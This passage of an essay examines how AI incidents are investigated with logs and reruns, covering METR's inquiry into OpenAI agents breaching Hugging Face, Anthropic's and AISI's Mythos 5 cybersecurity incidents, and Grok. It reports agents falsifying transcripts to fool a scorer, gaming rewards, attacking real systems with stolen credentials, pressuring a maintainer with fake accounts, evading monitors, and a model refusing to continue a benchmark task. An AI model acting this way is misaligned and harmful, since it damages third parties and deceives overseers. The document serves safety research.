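Most of them were looking for clues about how OpenAI scored the test. They had worked out the flags long before, but believed the scorer would also check how they had found the flags. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their results.

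Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI linked the breach to its models on July 20, a day after a security alert. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available with its normal safeguards.

### Six days at OpenAI

Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI between July 29 and August 16. They had agreed with the company on seven questions:

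- Which models were involved?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did the agents do, and in what order?
- What was their reasoning?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- How did they collaborate?
- Did the nature of the test contribute? (OpenAI asked for this one.)

The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 in free API credits, mostly to have GPT-5.6 Sol read the logs. They published their report on August 26, about six weeks after the attack ended, which is very fast for an accident investigation.

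On the investigators' first visit, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check what this selection missed, the investigators took a random sample of messages from the board on their second visit and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They could trace only three of the 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

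The company then invited the investigators back and gave them a much larger set of transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. This brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators could now trace 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that posted them, and they matched six more to a likely agent or script.

The extra transcripts changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully falsified some of their own records. They also learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was part of the name of an agent that had organised hundreds of others. An investigator who accepts the provider's first selection of logs could easily miss facts this important.

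### Gaps in the record

Like the Black Hawk's recorder, the transcripts did not record when each event happened. OpenAI said it did not have enough time or computing power to recover the timing of individual actions. The investigators estimated it from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, and assumed the steps in between were evenly spaced.

To check the method, they hid about 139,000 of the known times and tried to predict them. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The test was also easier than the real task because known times tend to be close together. The order of two events an hour apart is therefore usually, but not always, reliable.

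Some activity is missing from the transcripts. Occasionally, an agent's virtual computer returned to an earlier state, which erased the latest part of the agent's transcript and memory. The agent's messages stayed on the board, and one agent noted in its reasoning that it didn't remember sending some of its own. Other transcripts end too early. METR estimates that it had just over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

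Playback also left some simple questions open. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including those coordinating the attack. METR suspects that some outside process shut them down. OpenAI's operating records might show why they stopped, but a rerun would not.

### Falsified records

The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they developed ways to make it look as if they had run one command when they had really run another. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the falsified entries it found were small, obvious tests. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST".

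METR can't rule out subtler cases, and the true number is probably somewhat higher. Its automated search missed some falsified entries, including one by the agent that founded the board.

How much this matters depends on the kind of replay. METR says the agents never saw any output that was missing from the transcript. If so, the transcript is still an accurate record of the model's context, and an investigator could resample from it. But it would be a false record of what happened on the computer, so anyone who tried to restore the computer by rerunning the logged commands, as Liu and Lu did in AppWorld, could end up with the wrong state. That mismatch could show investigators where to look for a falsified entry.

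OpenAI's account seems to conflict with METR's on this point. OpenAI writes in its technical report that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. METR found falsified output in transcripts that OpenAI supplied. Those transcripts may differ from the logs that graders and monitors read, but neither organization reconciles the two statements in its report. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publishing its own.

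### An analyst that had taken part

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, and the three investigators could not read them in six days. They gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that had taken part in the attack. These analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only a fraction of them.

Some of the errors they caught were serious. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested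 that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the submission.

METR did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but is not confident that it would have noticed if the model had lied. The NTSB does not let the parties to an accident take part in its analysis, and GPT-5.6 Sol was in a similar position to those parties. Giving a sample of the transcripts to an open-weight model from another developer would have been a useful check, with that model running on OpenAI's computers so that the data stayed there.

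Without AI help, though, the investigators would realistically have had to conduct a much narrower inquiry or a much longer one.

### The model that nobody could query

METR's account of its methods says that it traced messages, estimated times, sorted messages by wording and subject, and ran twelve searches of all the transcripts for particular behaviours, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents. The account does not mention rerunning any agent, even for a single step.

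The investigators' main obstacle was that they had no access to the internal research model. OpenAI had locked down the model's weights by July 23 and stopped all use of it on July 25. OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers could not use the model either.

OpenAI still has the weights, in restricted storage. It therefore *chose* to make a rerun impossible, and it could reverse that choice.

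There was good reason to stop the model quickly, because it had helped break through several layers of security and OpenAI was still finding out in late July how far the agents had got. Ruling out every later test is harder to justify. Recomputation produces no new actions, and without a harness nothing would carry out a resampled command. Both kinds of replay could run on a machine with no outside connection. Loading the weights onto any machine creates some risk of theft or error, but a company that trains such models has to manage that risk anyway.

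Some critics suspect that OpenAI also wanted to protect trade secrets. It did remove details of the model's training from METR's report for that reason, but this is weak evidence about why it locked the model away.

The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, including a version without its cybersecurity filters, and 122 transcripts from agents that ran on it, so in principle they could have resampled some of those agents' decisions. They had little time, and the results might not have applied to the research model, but rerunning one decision a few hundred times would have cost little compared with the $400,000 spent on reading.

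### What reruns could have tested

Both reports explain why the agents behaved as they did, but mostly by reading logs, which Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue cannot establish a cause.

Take the impossible tasks. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from this group. An unsolved task was therefore far more likely to come up than a solved one:

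(0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700) ≈ 47 times as likely

The gap is so large that the tasks' difficulty almost certainly mattered. But the unsolved tasks may have differed from the others in ways besides difficulty, and the figure doesn't show how many agents would have attacked Hugging Face if every task had been solvable. An investigator could give agents solvable versions of the same tasks and count how many still turn to the board. This looks feasible, since the agents had built solvable versions of many tasks while trying to cheat.

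OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board if they used more reasoning effort. This comparison is somewhat closer to an experiment, because the company set the agents' reasoning budgets itself. If it set them without regard to the task, the comparison is good evidence that long runs increased the risk.

Investigators could more easily isolate the influence of other agents. OpenAI describes a case in which an agent paused because running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first continued. An investigator could restore the context just before that message arrived and let the model continue 200 times with the message and 200 times without it. If the agent went ahead in 90% of the runs with the message and 85% without it, the message would have made little difference, even if it looks important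 in the log.

Reruns could also test the agents' stated motives. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack around its busiest hour for new participants, and it labeled 97 as showing interest in the scorer. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely. In a counterfactual rerun, they could tell the agents at the start that the scorer checks only the flag. If most of the agents then submitted the flag and stopped, that would be much better evidence of the motive than their own words.

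The motive matters because the same action can have different explanations. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a bad action is not enough to show that a model is misaligned, and that researchers who have investigated concerning behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. In this incident, the agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, so a simple misunderstanding is unlikely. It is less clear whether they would have done something worse for the same reward.

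Rerunning the whole incident would be much less informative. The agents influenced each other constantly, so a small difference in one early message could change everything after it. A run of more than a thousand agents over several days would also count as only one sample. METR thinks the agents achieved things together that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, but acknowledges that it is hard to judge how difficult some of these steps were without more experiments. It would be more practical to run many agents separately, with no message board, and see how far they get.

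### Questions that were out of scope

OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from June 26 to July 13, and almost all the transcripts came from the last week of that period. The inquiry therefore left out related behavior in training runs since May, when agents were already using improvised message boards and reaching the internet without permission. It also left out a related event after July 13, when agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

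The agreement also excluded several broader questions, and reruns could have helped with some of them:

| Question left out | Could reruns answer it? |
|---|---|
| Was this part of a broader pattern? | Partly. Logs of other runs are the main evidence, but reruns on other tasks would help |
| Would the agents have done something more harmful in other circumstances? | Yes, by changing the circumstances in a sealed copy |
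| How did training produce this behaviour? | Partly. Saved copies of the model could show when it appeared, but finding the cause would require retraining |
| Would the usual safeguards have stopped it? | Largely, by running the safeguards on the recorded actions and then letting the agents respond |
| How far did the intrusion go? | No. This requires records from the affected companies |
| Did OpenAI respond well? | No. This requires interviews and company records |

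The question about more harmful behaviour is probably the most important that replay could address. Investigators cannot settle it from the transcripts, because these contain only the circumstances that happened to arise.

To investigate the training question, OpenAI used monitors to search the logs of past training runs. It found that agents probed their surroundings more and more during one run that contributed to the research model, and that some of this behaviour had earned rewards. OpenAI concludes that this "may have contributed" to the incident. That caution is appropriate because OpenAI did not report retraining a model without those rewards.

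### OpenAI's own partial replays

OpenAI replayed some of the incident to test its safeguards. It took monitors that read a model's reasoning, ran them on the old logs, and concluded that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also tested a system that reviews an agent's actions before the agent carries them out, and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous ones. Both tests resemble Chawla and Koul's cut-point replay, with only the safeguard running live.

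This is good evidence that the logs contained clear warning signs. It is weaker evidence that the monitors would catch the next incident, because OpenAI had used what it learned from this one to make them better at detecting the same kinds of behaviour. OpenAI also doesn't report how many false alarms the monitors would have raised in the same period. Uber's claim about its revised software after the Tempe crash had a similar weakness.

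An earlier alert might not have prevented the breach, either. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security tool raised an alarm on June 27, two weeks before the breach. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the internal service as a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop it. Replaying the logs can't show whether different staff would have decided otherwise. OpenAI has since changed its rule for the most severe alerts, and responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

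OpenAI also ran a new experiment to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that the rate can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model has the harness and system prompt from OpenAI's commercial products. This is the closest either report comes to a counterfactual rerun, and it suggests that the test conditions mattered a great deal.

But the experiment started new runs instead of continuing logged ones. It also changed the harness and the prompt together, so it can't show which change helped. OpenAI does not name the model it tested. If it ran the experiment after July 25, it must have used a different model from the main one in the incident.

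### Who controlled the investigation?

The NTSB decides what to investigate, takes custody of the wreckage and writes its own conclusions. METR had none of these powers. OpenAI set the dates, agreed on the questions and chose which data to hand over. The investigators could ask for more data, and often got it, but they had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure.

OpenAI also had a large say in what the public could read. It could remove any non-public information except the scope and terms of the inquiry. The private version of the report had more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and METR changed emphasis and tone as well as making corrections. The published report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else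 important to the conclusions.

Critics have argued that such an inquiry should not be called independent. They say OpenAI got credit for inviting outsiders without facing real scrutiny, and that METR's access to future incidents depends on the company's goodwill. They also objected that the team was too small and the scope too narrow. Several praised the investigators' work but criticized the terms of the inquiry.

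METR acknowledges that it relies on good relationships with AI companies and that it knew a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. This affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, but it stands by its findings. It also says that OpenAI was forthcoming, sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and bringing the team back twice to fill gaps.

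The public would have learned much less about the falsified records and the weaknesses in the evidence from OpenAI's report alone, and METR's long list of its own limitations makes its findings easier to trust. But the critics are right that an investigator is in a weaker position when they have to consider whether the company will invite them back than when they have a legal right to be there, even if everyone involved acted honestly.

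The choice of dates can exclude important evidence. In the Washington collision, the NTSB found some of the most important evidence in records from the years before the crash. The comparable warnings at OpenAI came in May and June, when one team saw agents using a message board and staff decided not to stop a run. OpenAI disclosed these events itself and says it is still reviewing how it handled them, but the outside investigators had no mandate to review its handling.

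### METR's framework for future inquiries

On July 28, 2026, the day before its staff arrived at OpenAI, METR set out what a proper investigation would need in *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents, and it wants independent researchers to lead or thoroughly review the investigation of the worst ones.

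The framework has two parts. The first covers the behaviour: which models were involved, what safeguards were active, how the agents reasoned, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. The second covers the causes, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would work.

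It also lists the access that investigators would need. At OpenAI they got only part of it:

| Access in METR's framework | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | Nearly complete transcripts for one week |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
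| Automated searches of the training data | None |
| Retraining without parts of the data, for the most thorough inquiries | None |

METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early inquiries to establish the basic facts sooner. The six days at OpenAI fit the description of a narrower inquiry. A short first inquiry is reasonable as long as the evidence, including a copy of the model that investigators can run, is kept for a longer one.

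The framework's main weakness is that companies can ignore it. A company that expects embarrassing results can decline to run the model, and METR has no power to require the run.

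## Has replay yet produced a better understanding of incidents?

Replay has improved the explanation of at least one set of incidents. In September 2026, after rerunning parts of three break-ins by its own models, Anthropic withdrew much of what it had said about the break-ins in July. The other published cases are weaker evidence, because some companies reported no reruns and others described theirs too briefly for outsiders to judge.

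### What would count as better

A company can easily claim to understand a failure. Five things are possible to check in a published account:

- *Cause named.* The account identifies something specific that made the failure more likely.
- *Cause confirmed.* Someone changed the suspected cause and the failure rate changed.
- *Fix tested.* Someone tried the repair on the original failure, as Chawla and Koul did with their repaired tools.
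- *No return.* The same kind of failure has not happened again since the repair.
- *Useful to others.* Outsiders learn enough to check the finding or protect their own systems.

"No return" is the hardest test to interpret. The invented shop's agent might go a year without deleting another table because nobody asks it to clean up a database. An account can also do well on several of these tests without any replay, as the NTSB's account of the Uber crash in Tempe did.

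### Anthropic's change of mind

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. Anthropic had searched its old logs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Each model's task was to break into a fictional company and retrieve a piece of data. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

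Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. The models' reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, so the company concluded that the models had attacked real targets by mistake. Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) retracted that account. The company now thinks the reasoning was biased towards calling everything simulated, and that it relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

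The worst of the three incidents involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and Anthropic thinks they all belonged to security firms that scan new packages. The model used credentials leaked by one of these firms to enter that firm's live database.

Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the log, without the surrounding context, and asked whether the result came from a real system. Anthropic reports that the copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly made that judgement in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions. The model could recognise the evidence but rarely did so during the task.

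The company then edited the output leading up to the point where the model was about to commit to the PyPI plan, making the internet look more obviously real, and resampled from that point. The share of continuations in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. If an honest mistake had been the main cause, raising doubts that it was in a simulation should have made the model act outside its test environment less often.

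When Anthropic removed the uncertainty by adding a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. Reminders about the limits of the task also worked, but only briefly. The model stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder came immediately before its next action, and in 40% when it came three turns earlier.

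Resampling also made one of the other logs look less reassuring. An internal research model had broken into an outside system, recognised the name of a real company and stopped. When Anthropic restarted it from that point and let it take up to ten more actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of runs. The reruns suggest that the original stop was lucky, though someone reading only the log would have seen a model that stops when it realises it is doing harm.

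How lucky depends on something Anthropic couldn't determine. If every ten actions gave the model a fresh and independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance that it would stop within 400 actions would be

1 − 0.945⁴⁰ ≈ 0.90

But if the model tends to repeat its earlier decision, it might never stop.

The third model, Claude Opus 4.7, had attacked a company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. Its reasoning acknowledged that the company was real, so a mistaken belief in a simulation could not explain the attack. Anthropic tested two other explanations by adding different information to the log:

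| Information added | Runs in which the model acted against the company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing an established business | 67% |
| A banner stating that access is not permitted | 23% |
| An operator's note prohibiting access | 0% |

The model's behaviour therefore depended much more on whether it appeared to have permission than on whether the company looked real. Replay should be able to provide this kind of result, and nobody could have got it by reading the log.

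The experiments have limits. In the longer reruns, another Claude model simulated the tool results, and AI graders classified most of the outputs. The reruns also began partway through the original runs, so some of the bad behaviour may have come from the model continuing what it had already been doing. Anthropic says it still trusts the models' reasoning and their answers to follow-up questions more than resampling, because researchers have more experience with them. This is a little surprising, since taking the reasoning at face value misled the company in July.

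### Testing the repairs

Anthropic ran several of its safeguards on the original transcripts. Its new monitors for escapes from test environments reliably caught the behaviour. The classifier that blocks dangerous actions in Claude Code would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's.

Another monitor, which reviews logs afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The reasoning that had misled people at Anthropic had also kept the monitor from flagging many of the actions. The company can use this finding to improve its monitoring, whatever ultimately caused the incident.

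Anthropic also tested newer models. When replayed from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to the PyPI plan, Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of samples and Mythos 5.1 in about 85%. In a simulated exercise built to resemble the incidents, 82% of Mythos 5 runs and 33% of Mythos 5.1 runs included a severely harmful action. However, Mythos 5.1 took such actions only after stating that the environment was fake, which was true of the simulation. The test can't show how the model would behave if it reached the real internet again.

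The investigation also made some progress on training, where replay is usually least helpful. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 saved midway through one stage of its training and trained another version from it, with more exercises that reward a model for respecting limits, such as accepting that a task is impossible. This version averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Some of the difference may be due to chance in training, since Anthropic tested only one retrained version. Anthropic had left some early exercises of this kind out of Mythos 5's training, partly because it feared they made the model lazy. It now considers this a mistake that probably contributed, though it did not find a single root cause.

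### An outside inquiry with no published result

Anthropic made most of these findings about its own product. It has published the full Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check the company's interpretation of it, but checking the reruns requires access to the model.

METR signed an agreement with Anthropic to investigate the same incidents independently. Anthropic promised METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. If that period began when Anthropic announced the agreement, it would have ended in early November. As of early December 2026, no report from this inquiry appears to be public.

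The inquiry has already improved the evidence, though. Anthropic's July search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a group of others involving internet access. Staff found the missing transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, and identified a fourth incident in them, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe.

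### Two investigations of the same incident

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar accident in July 2026 while testing Mythos 5. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. AISI therefore had a rough estimate of the failure rate, between about 11% and 35%, before any replay.

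AISI rebuilt the test as a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking the people it targeted were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other providers behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

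Anthropic analysed the incident separately and published its account on the same day. Similar findings from two organisations are more convincing than one company's alone, and AISI had no product to defend, although it was investigating an accident in its own test. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two disagree about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may be better at recognising tests. More reruns of the same simulation would not settle this, because a model that recognises tests could behave well in every rerun.

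### Grok's instructions

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler on the social network X. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI traced the posts to an update on the night of July 7 that added outdated instructions to Grok's context. The update was live for 16 hours.

xAI said it had carried out "multiple ablations and experiments", meaning that it removed parts of the instructions to see which ones mattered. Willison (2025) quotes the three lines that it blamed. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. xAI's explanation was that these lines made Grok echo whatever hatred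 was already in a thread.

This is a counterfactual rerun, and its result is specific and plausible. But the published statement gives no failure rates, so outsiders can't tell whether one line caused most of the failures or whether all three had to be present. There is also another possible cause. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points out that a few days earlier xAI had changed Grok's public instructions to tell it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. xAI could have tested Grok with the outdated lines, with the new one, with both and with neither, and published the four failure rates. When Anthropic removed lines from Claude Code's system prompt in 2026, it at least published the size of the effect.

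xAI said it had removed the faulty code and rebuilt the system. Dataconomy notes that Grok had caused another controversy in May. On that occasion it had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI had blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. Finding the harmful lines in July did not explain why a bad change to the instructions had reached the public twice in two months.

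### Two cases where replay played little visible part

OpenAI said that a new training reward, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, probably contributed to GPT-4o's flattery after the April 2025 update. It thought the reward might have weakened the signal that had been keeping flattery in check. OpenAI quickly restored the previous version but did not report retraining the model without the new reward to see whether the flattery disappeared.

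The most useful lesson in those accounts was about how OpenAI decided to release the model. Some expert testers had told the company before the release that the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but user ratings looked good and it went ahead. OpenAI has since said that problems with a model's behaviour can block a launch. It could learn this lesson from its own records and discussions, and a rerun would not have revealed it.

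Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described several milder failures, including Claude's submission of sensitive forms on real websites, among them incomplete visa applications on the US State Department's site. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude submitted one application in May and 19 more in August, and that the government had not processed any of them when they came to light. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that Claude submitted the applications after the practice websites failed to load.

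*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has now cut live web access for internal evaluations. Like the Therac-20's independent circuits, this change should prevent further accidents even if nobody learns why the model carried on with the real site. But the August applications came after Anthropic had disclosed that other test agents had reached the real internet, so the company had not yet applied the lesson to every kind of test.

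### How the cases compare

The tables also include Anthropic's serving faults of August 2025 and METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. This is what the investigators had to work with:

| Case | Complete log? | Original model available? | Rerun done? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery, 2025 | Unclear | Yes, to OpenAI | None reported |
| Grok, 2025 | Unclear | Yes, to xAI | Yes, with edited instructions |
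| Anthropic's serving faults, 2025 | Partly, because of privacy controls | Yes, to Anthropic | Partly |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, 2026 | Yes, after further searches | Yes, to Anthropic | Yes, from points in the log |
| AISI's cybersecurity test, 2026 | Unclear | Yes | Yes, in a simulation |
| Hugging Face breach, 2026 | Nearly, for one week | Mostly not | Only of safeguards |
| Visa forms, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

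And this is how their accounts did on the five tests:

| Case | Cause named? | Cause confirmed? | Fix tested on the original failure? | Failure returned? | Useful to others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery | Suspected | No | Not reported | Unclear | Yes |
| Grok | Yes | According to xAI, without figures | Not reported | Unclear | Partly |
| Serving faults | Yes | Partly | Partly | Not known to have | Yes |
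| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | Partly | Yes for the situation, partly for training | Yes | Milder relatives did | Yes |
| AISI's cybersecurity test | Partly | Partly | Only in a simulation | Unclear | Yes |
| Hugging Face breach | Partly | No | Safeguards only | Unclear | Yes |
| Visa forms | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, before the fix | Partly |

The cases with reruns confirm a cause more often, but this is partly true by definition, because confirming a cause involves changing it and measuring the failure rate, which is itself a rerun. A fairer test would be whether failures return less often after an investigation that used replay. The table doesn't show this, because most of its entries on whether failures returned are unclear.

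### AI models as investigators

Investigators increasingly use AI to read the logs, as METR did at OpenAI. Sloan (2026), in *Slop-vestigation and the digital pantograph*, observes that nobody can read this much material, so it must either be read by another model or go unread. If models are poor at reading logs, investigators could have a complete log and still miss the step they should rerun.

*How good are slop-vestigators?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, introduces *MessageBoardAuditBench*, a benchmark that measures how well models do this. It uses a real case in which human researchers had found OpenAI agents leaving each other messages on an obscure German wiki. The benchmark's creators took 38 findings from the human report and checked that each could be discovered from the wiki's records. They then gave the records to twelve models, with 10 minutes, 30 minutes or two hours to work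 out what had happened and why.

Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average score of 51.5%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 48.6%. The share of findings recovered makes up 70% of the score, and the other 30% reflects how well the model's opening summary conveyed the story. Opus 5's result is partly the work of an older model, Opus 4.8, which took over midway through every two-hour Opus 5 run because Opus 5 refused to continue.

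Models generally scored higher with more time, although a few got worse. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 29% with ten minutes and 48.6% with two hours. Another Claude model graded the reports. The researchers scored 30 findings themselves, and their scores closely matched the model's on 26, but they had seen the model's scores first, so this is weak evidence that the grading is accurate.

OpenAI's models were less likely than others to suggest that the agents came from inside an AI company. They showed the same tendency when the records were altered to point to Anthropic, and the researchers found no statistically significant bias towards the models' own maker. This shared weakness is another reason to check an analysis with a different developer's model.

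One commenter objected that the benchmark tests reconstruction more than investigation, because someone had already collected the evidence. METR's staff also had to find the gaps and falsified entries in OpenAI's transcripts. The researchers agreed and guessed that models are not very good at asking for missing information. The benchmark also contains no model transcripts to rerun, so it measures only playback. A score near 50% is good enough for finding leads, but investigators should not treat an AI-written report as complete.

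### Aviation's record

The NTSB has issued more than 15,000 safety recommendations since 1967, and it says that recipients have acted acceptably on roughly four in five. The recommendations they reject or delay can be important, as the Washington collision showed, and adopting a recommendation doesn't prove that it prevented an accident.

Aviation's safety record is stronger evidence that investigations help. Between a crash near Buffalo in February 2009 and the Washington collision in January 2025, no crash of a US passenger airliner killed more than one person. Better equipment and training partly explain this record, but many of those improvements came from earlier investigations.

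AI has no comparable figure because no independent body issues recommendations and checks whether companies adopt them. AI companies often act faster. xAI disabled Grok's replies within a day, while the FAA took about six weeks to remove the dangerous helicopter route. But a company usually repairs only its own product. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all disclosed that agents in cybersecurity tests had attacked real targets. Most of the attacks happened before the first disclosure, so they don't simply show a failure to learn.

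The number of repeat accidents is also hard to interpret without knowing how many chances there were for one. Aviation measures accidents per flight or per flight hour. Anthropic found four incidents in 481 million transcripts, but most of those runs probably gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone, so dividing four by 481 million would greatly understate the risk.

### Why the comparison is unfair

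The published AI cases are not a random sample, because companies choose which failures to describe and how much to reveal, even when they invite outsiders. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was not about the incidents, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic could also have redacted or vetoed *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it removed nothing. An investigation whose replays revealed nothing is probably less likely to be published than one with a striking result.

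The seven AI cases all became public within about 18 months, which is too short to judge whether repairs last. The cases also differ greatly. Grok's failure concerned a few lines of text, while the Hugging Face breach involved more than a thousand agents.

Companies are also more likely to replay failures that are easy to replay. When a harmful instruction affects many replies, investigators need only a few hundred model calls to see whether removing it helps. Rare failures, and those that involve many agents on live systems, take much more work. If investigators replay mainly the easy failures, replay will look more successful than it would be on the difficult ones.

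### A controlled comparison

Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of investigations with and without replay. The closest comparison is between Anthropic's July and September accounts of the same three incidents, written before and after the company ran experiments. But by September it had also had six more weeks, had read the transcripts more carefully and had examined the models' internal states, so the change in its explanations can't be attributed to replay alone.

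To test whether replay improves understanding, researchers could build agent failures with known causes, such as an outdated note or a missing warning. They would randomly assign investigators to receive either the log alone or the log and the ability to rerun the agent, and give everyone the same amount of time. They would then apply each proposed repair and measure the failure rate in new runs.

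If investigators with only the log proposed a working repair half of the time, and those who could also rerun the agent did so three-quarters of the time, the experiment would need about 58 investigations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. That would be expensive with human experts but fairly cheap with AI investigators, and Canale and Soulis's simulated office could provide the setting. Some of the planted causes should lie outside the log, such as a manager's decision to let agents use the live password. Investigators who can rerun the agent might focus on the model and never ask about the manager.
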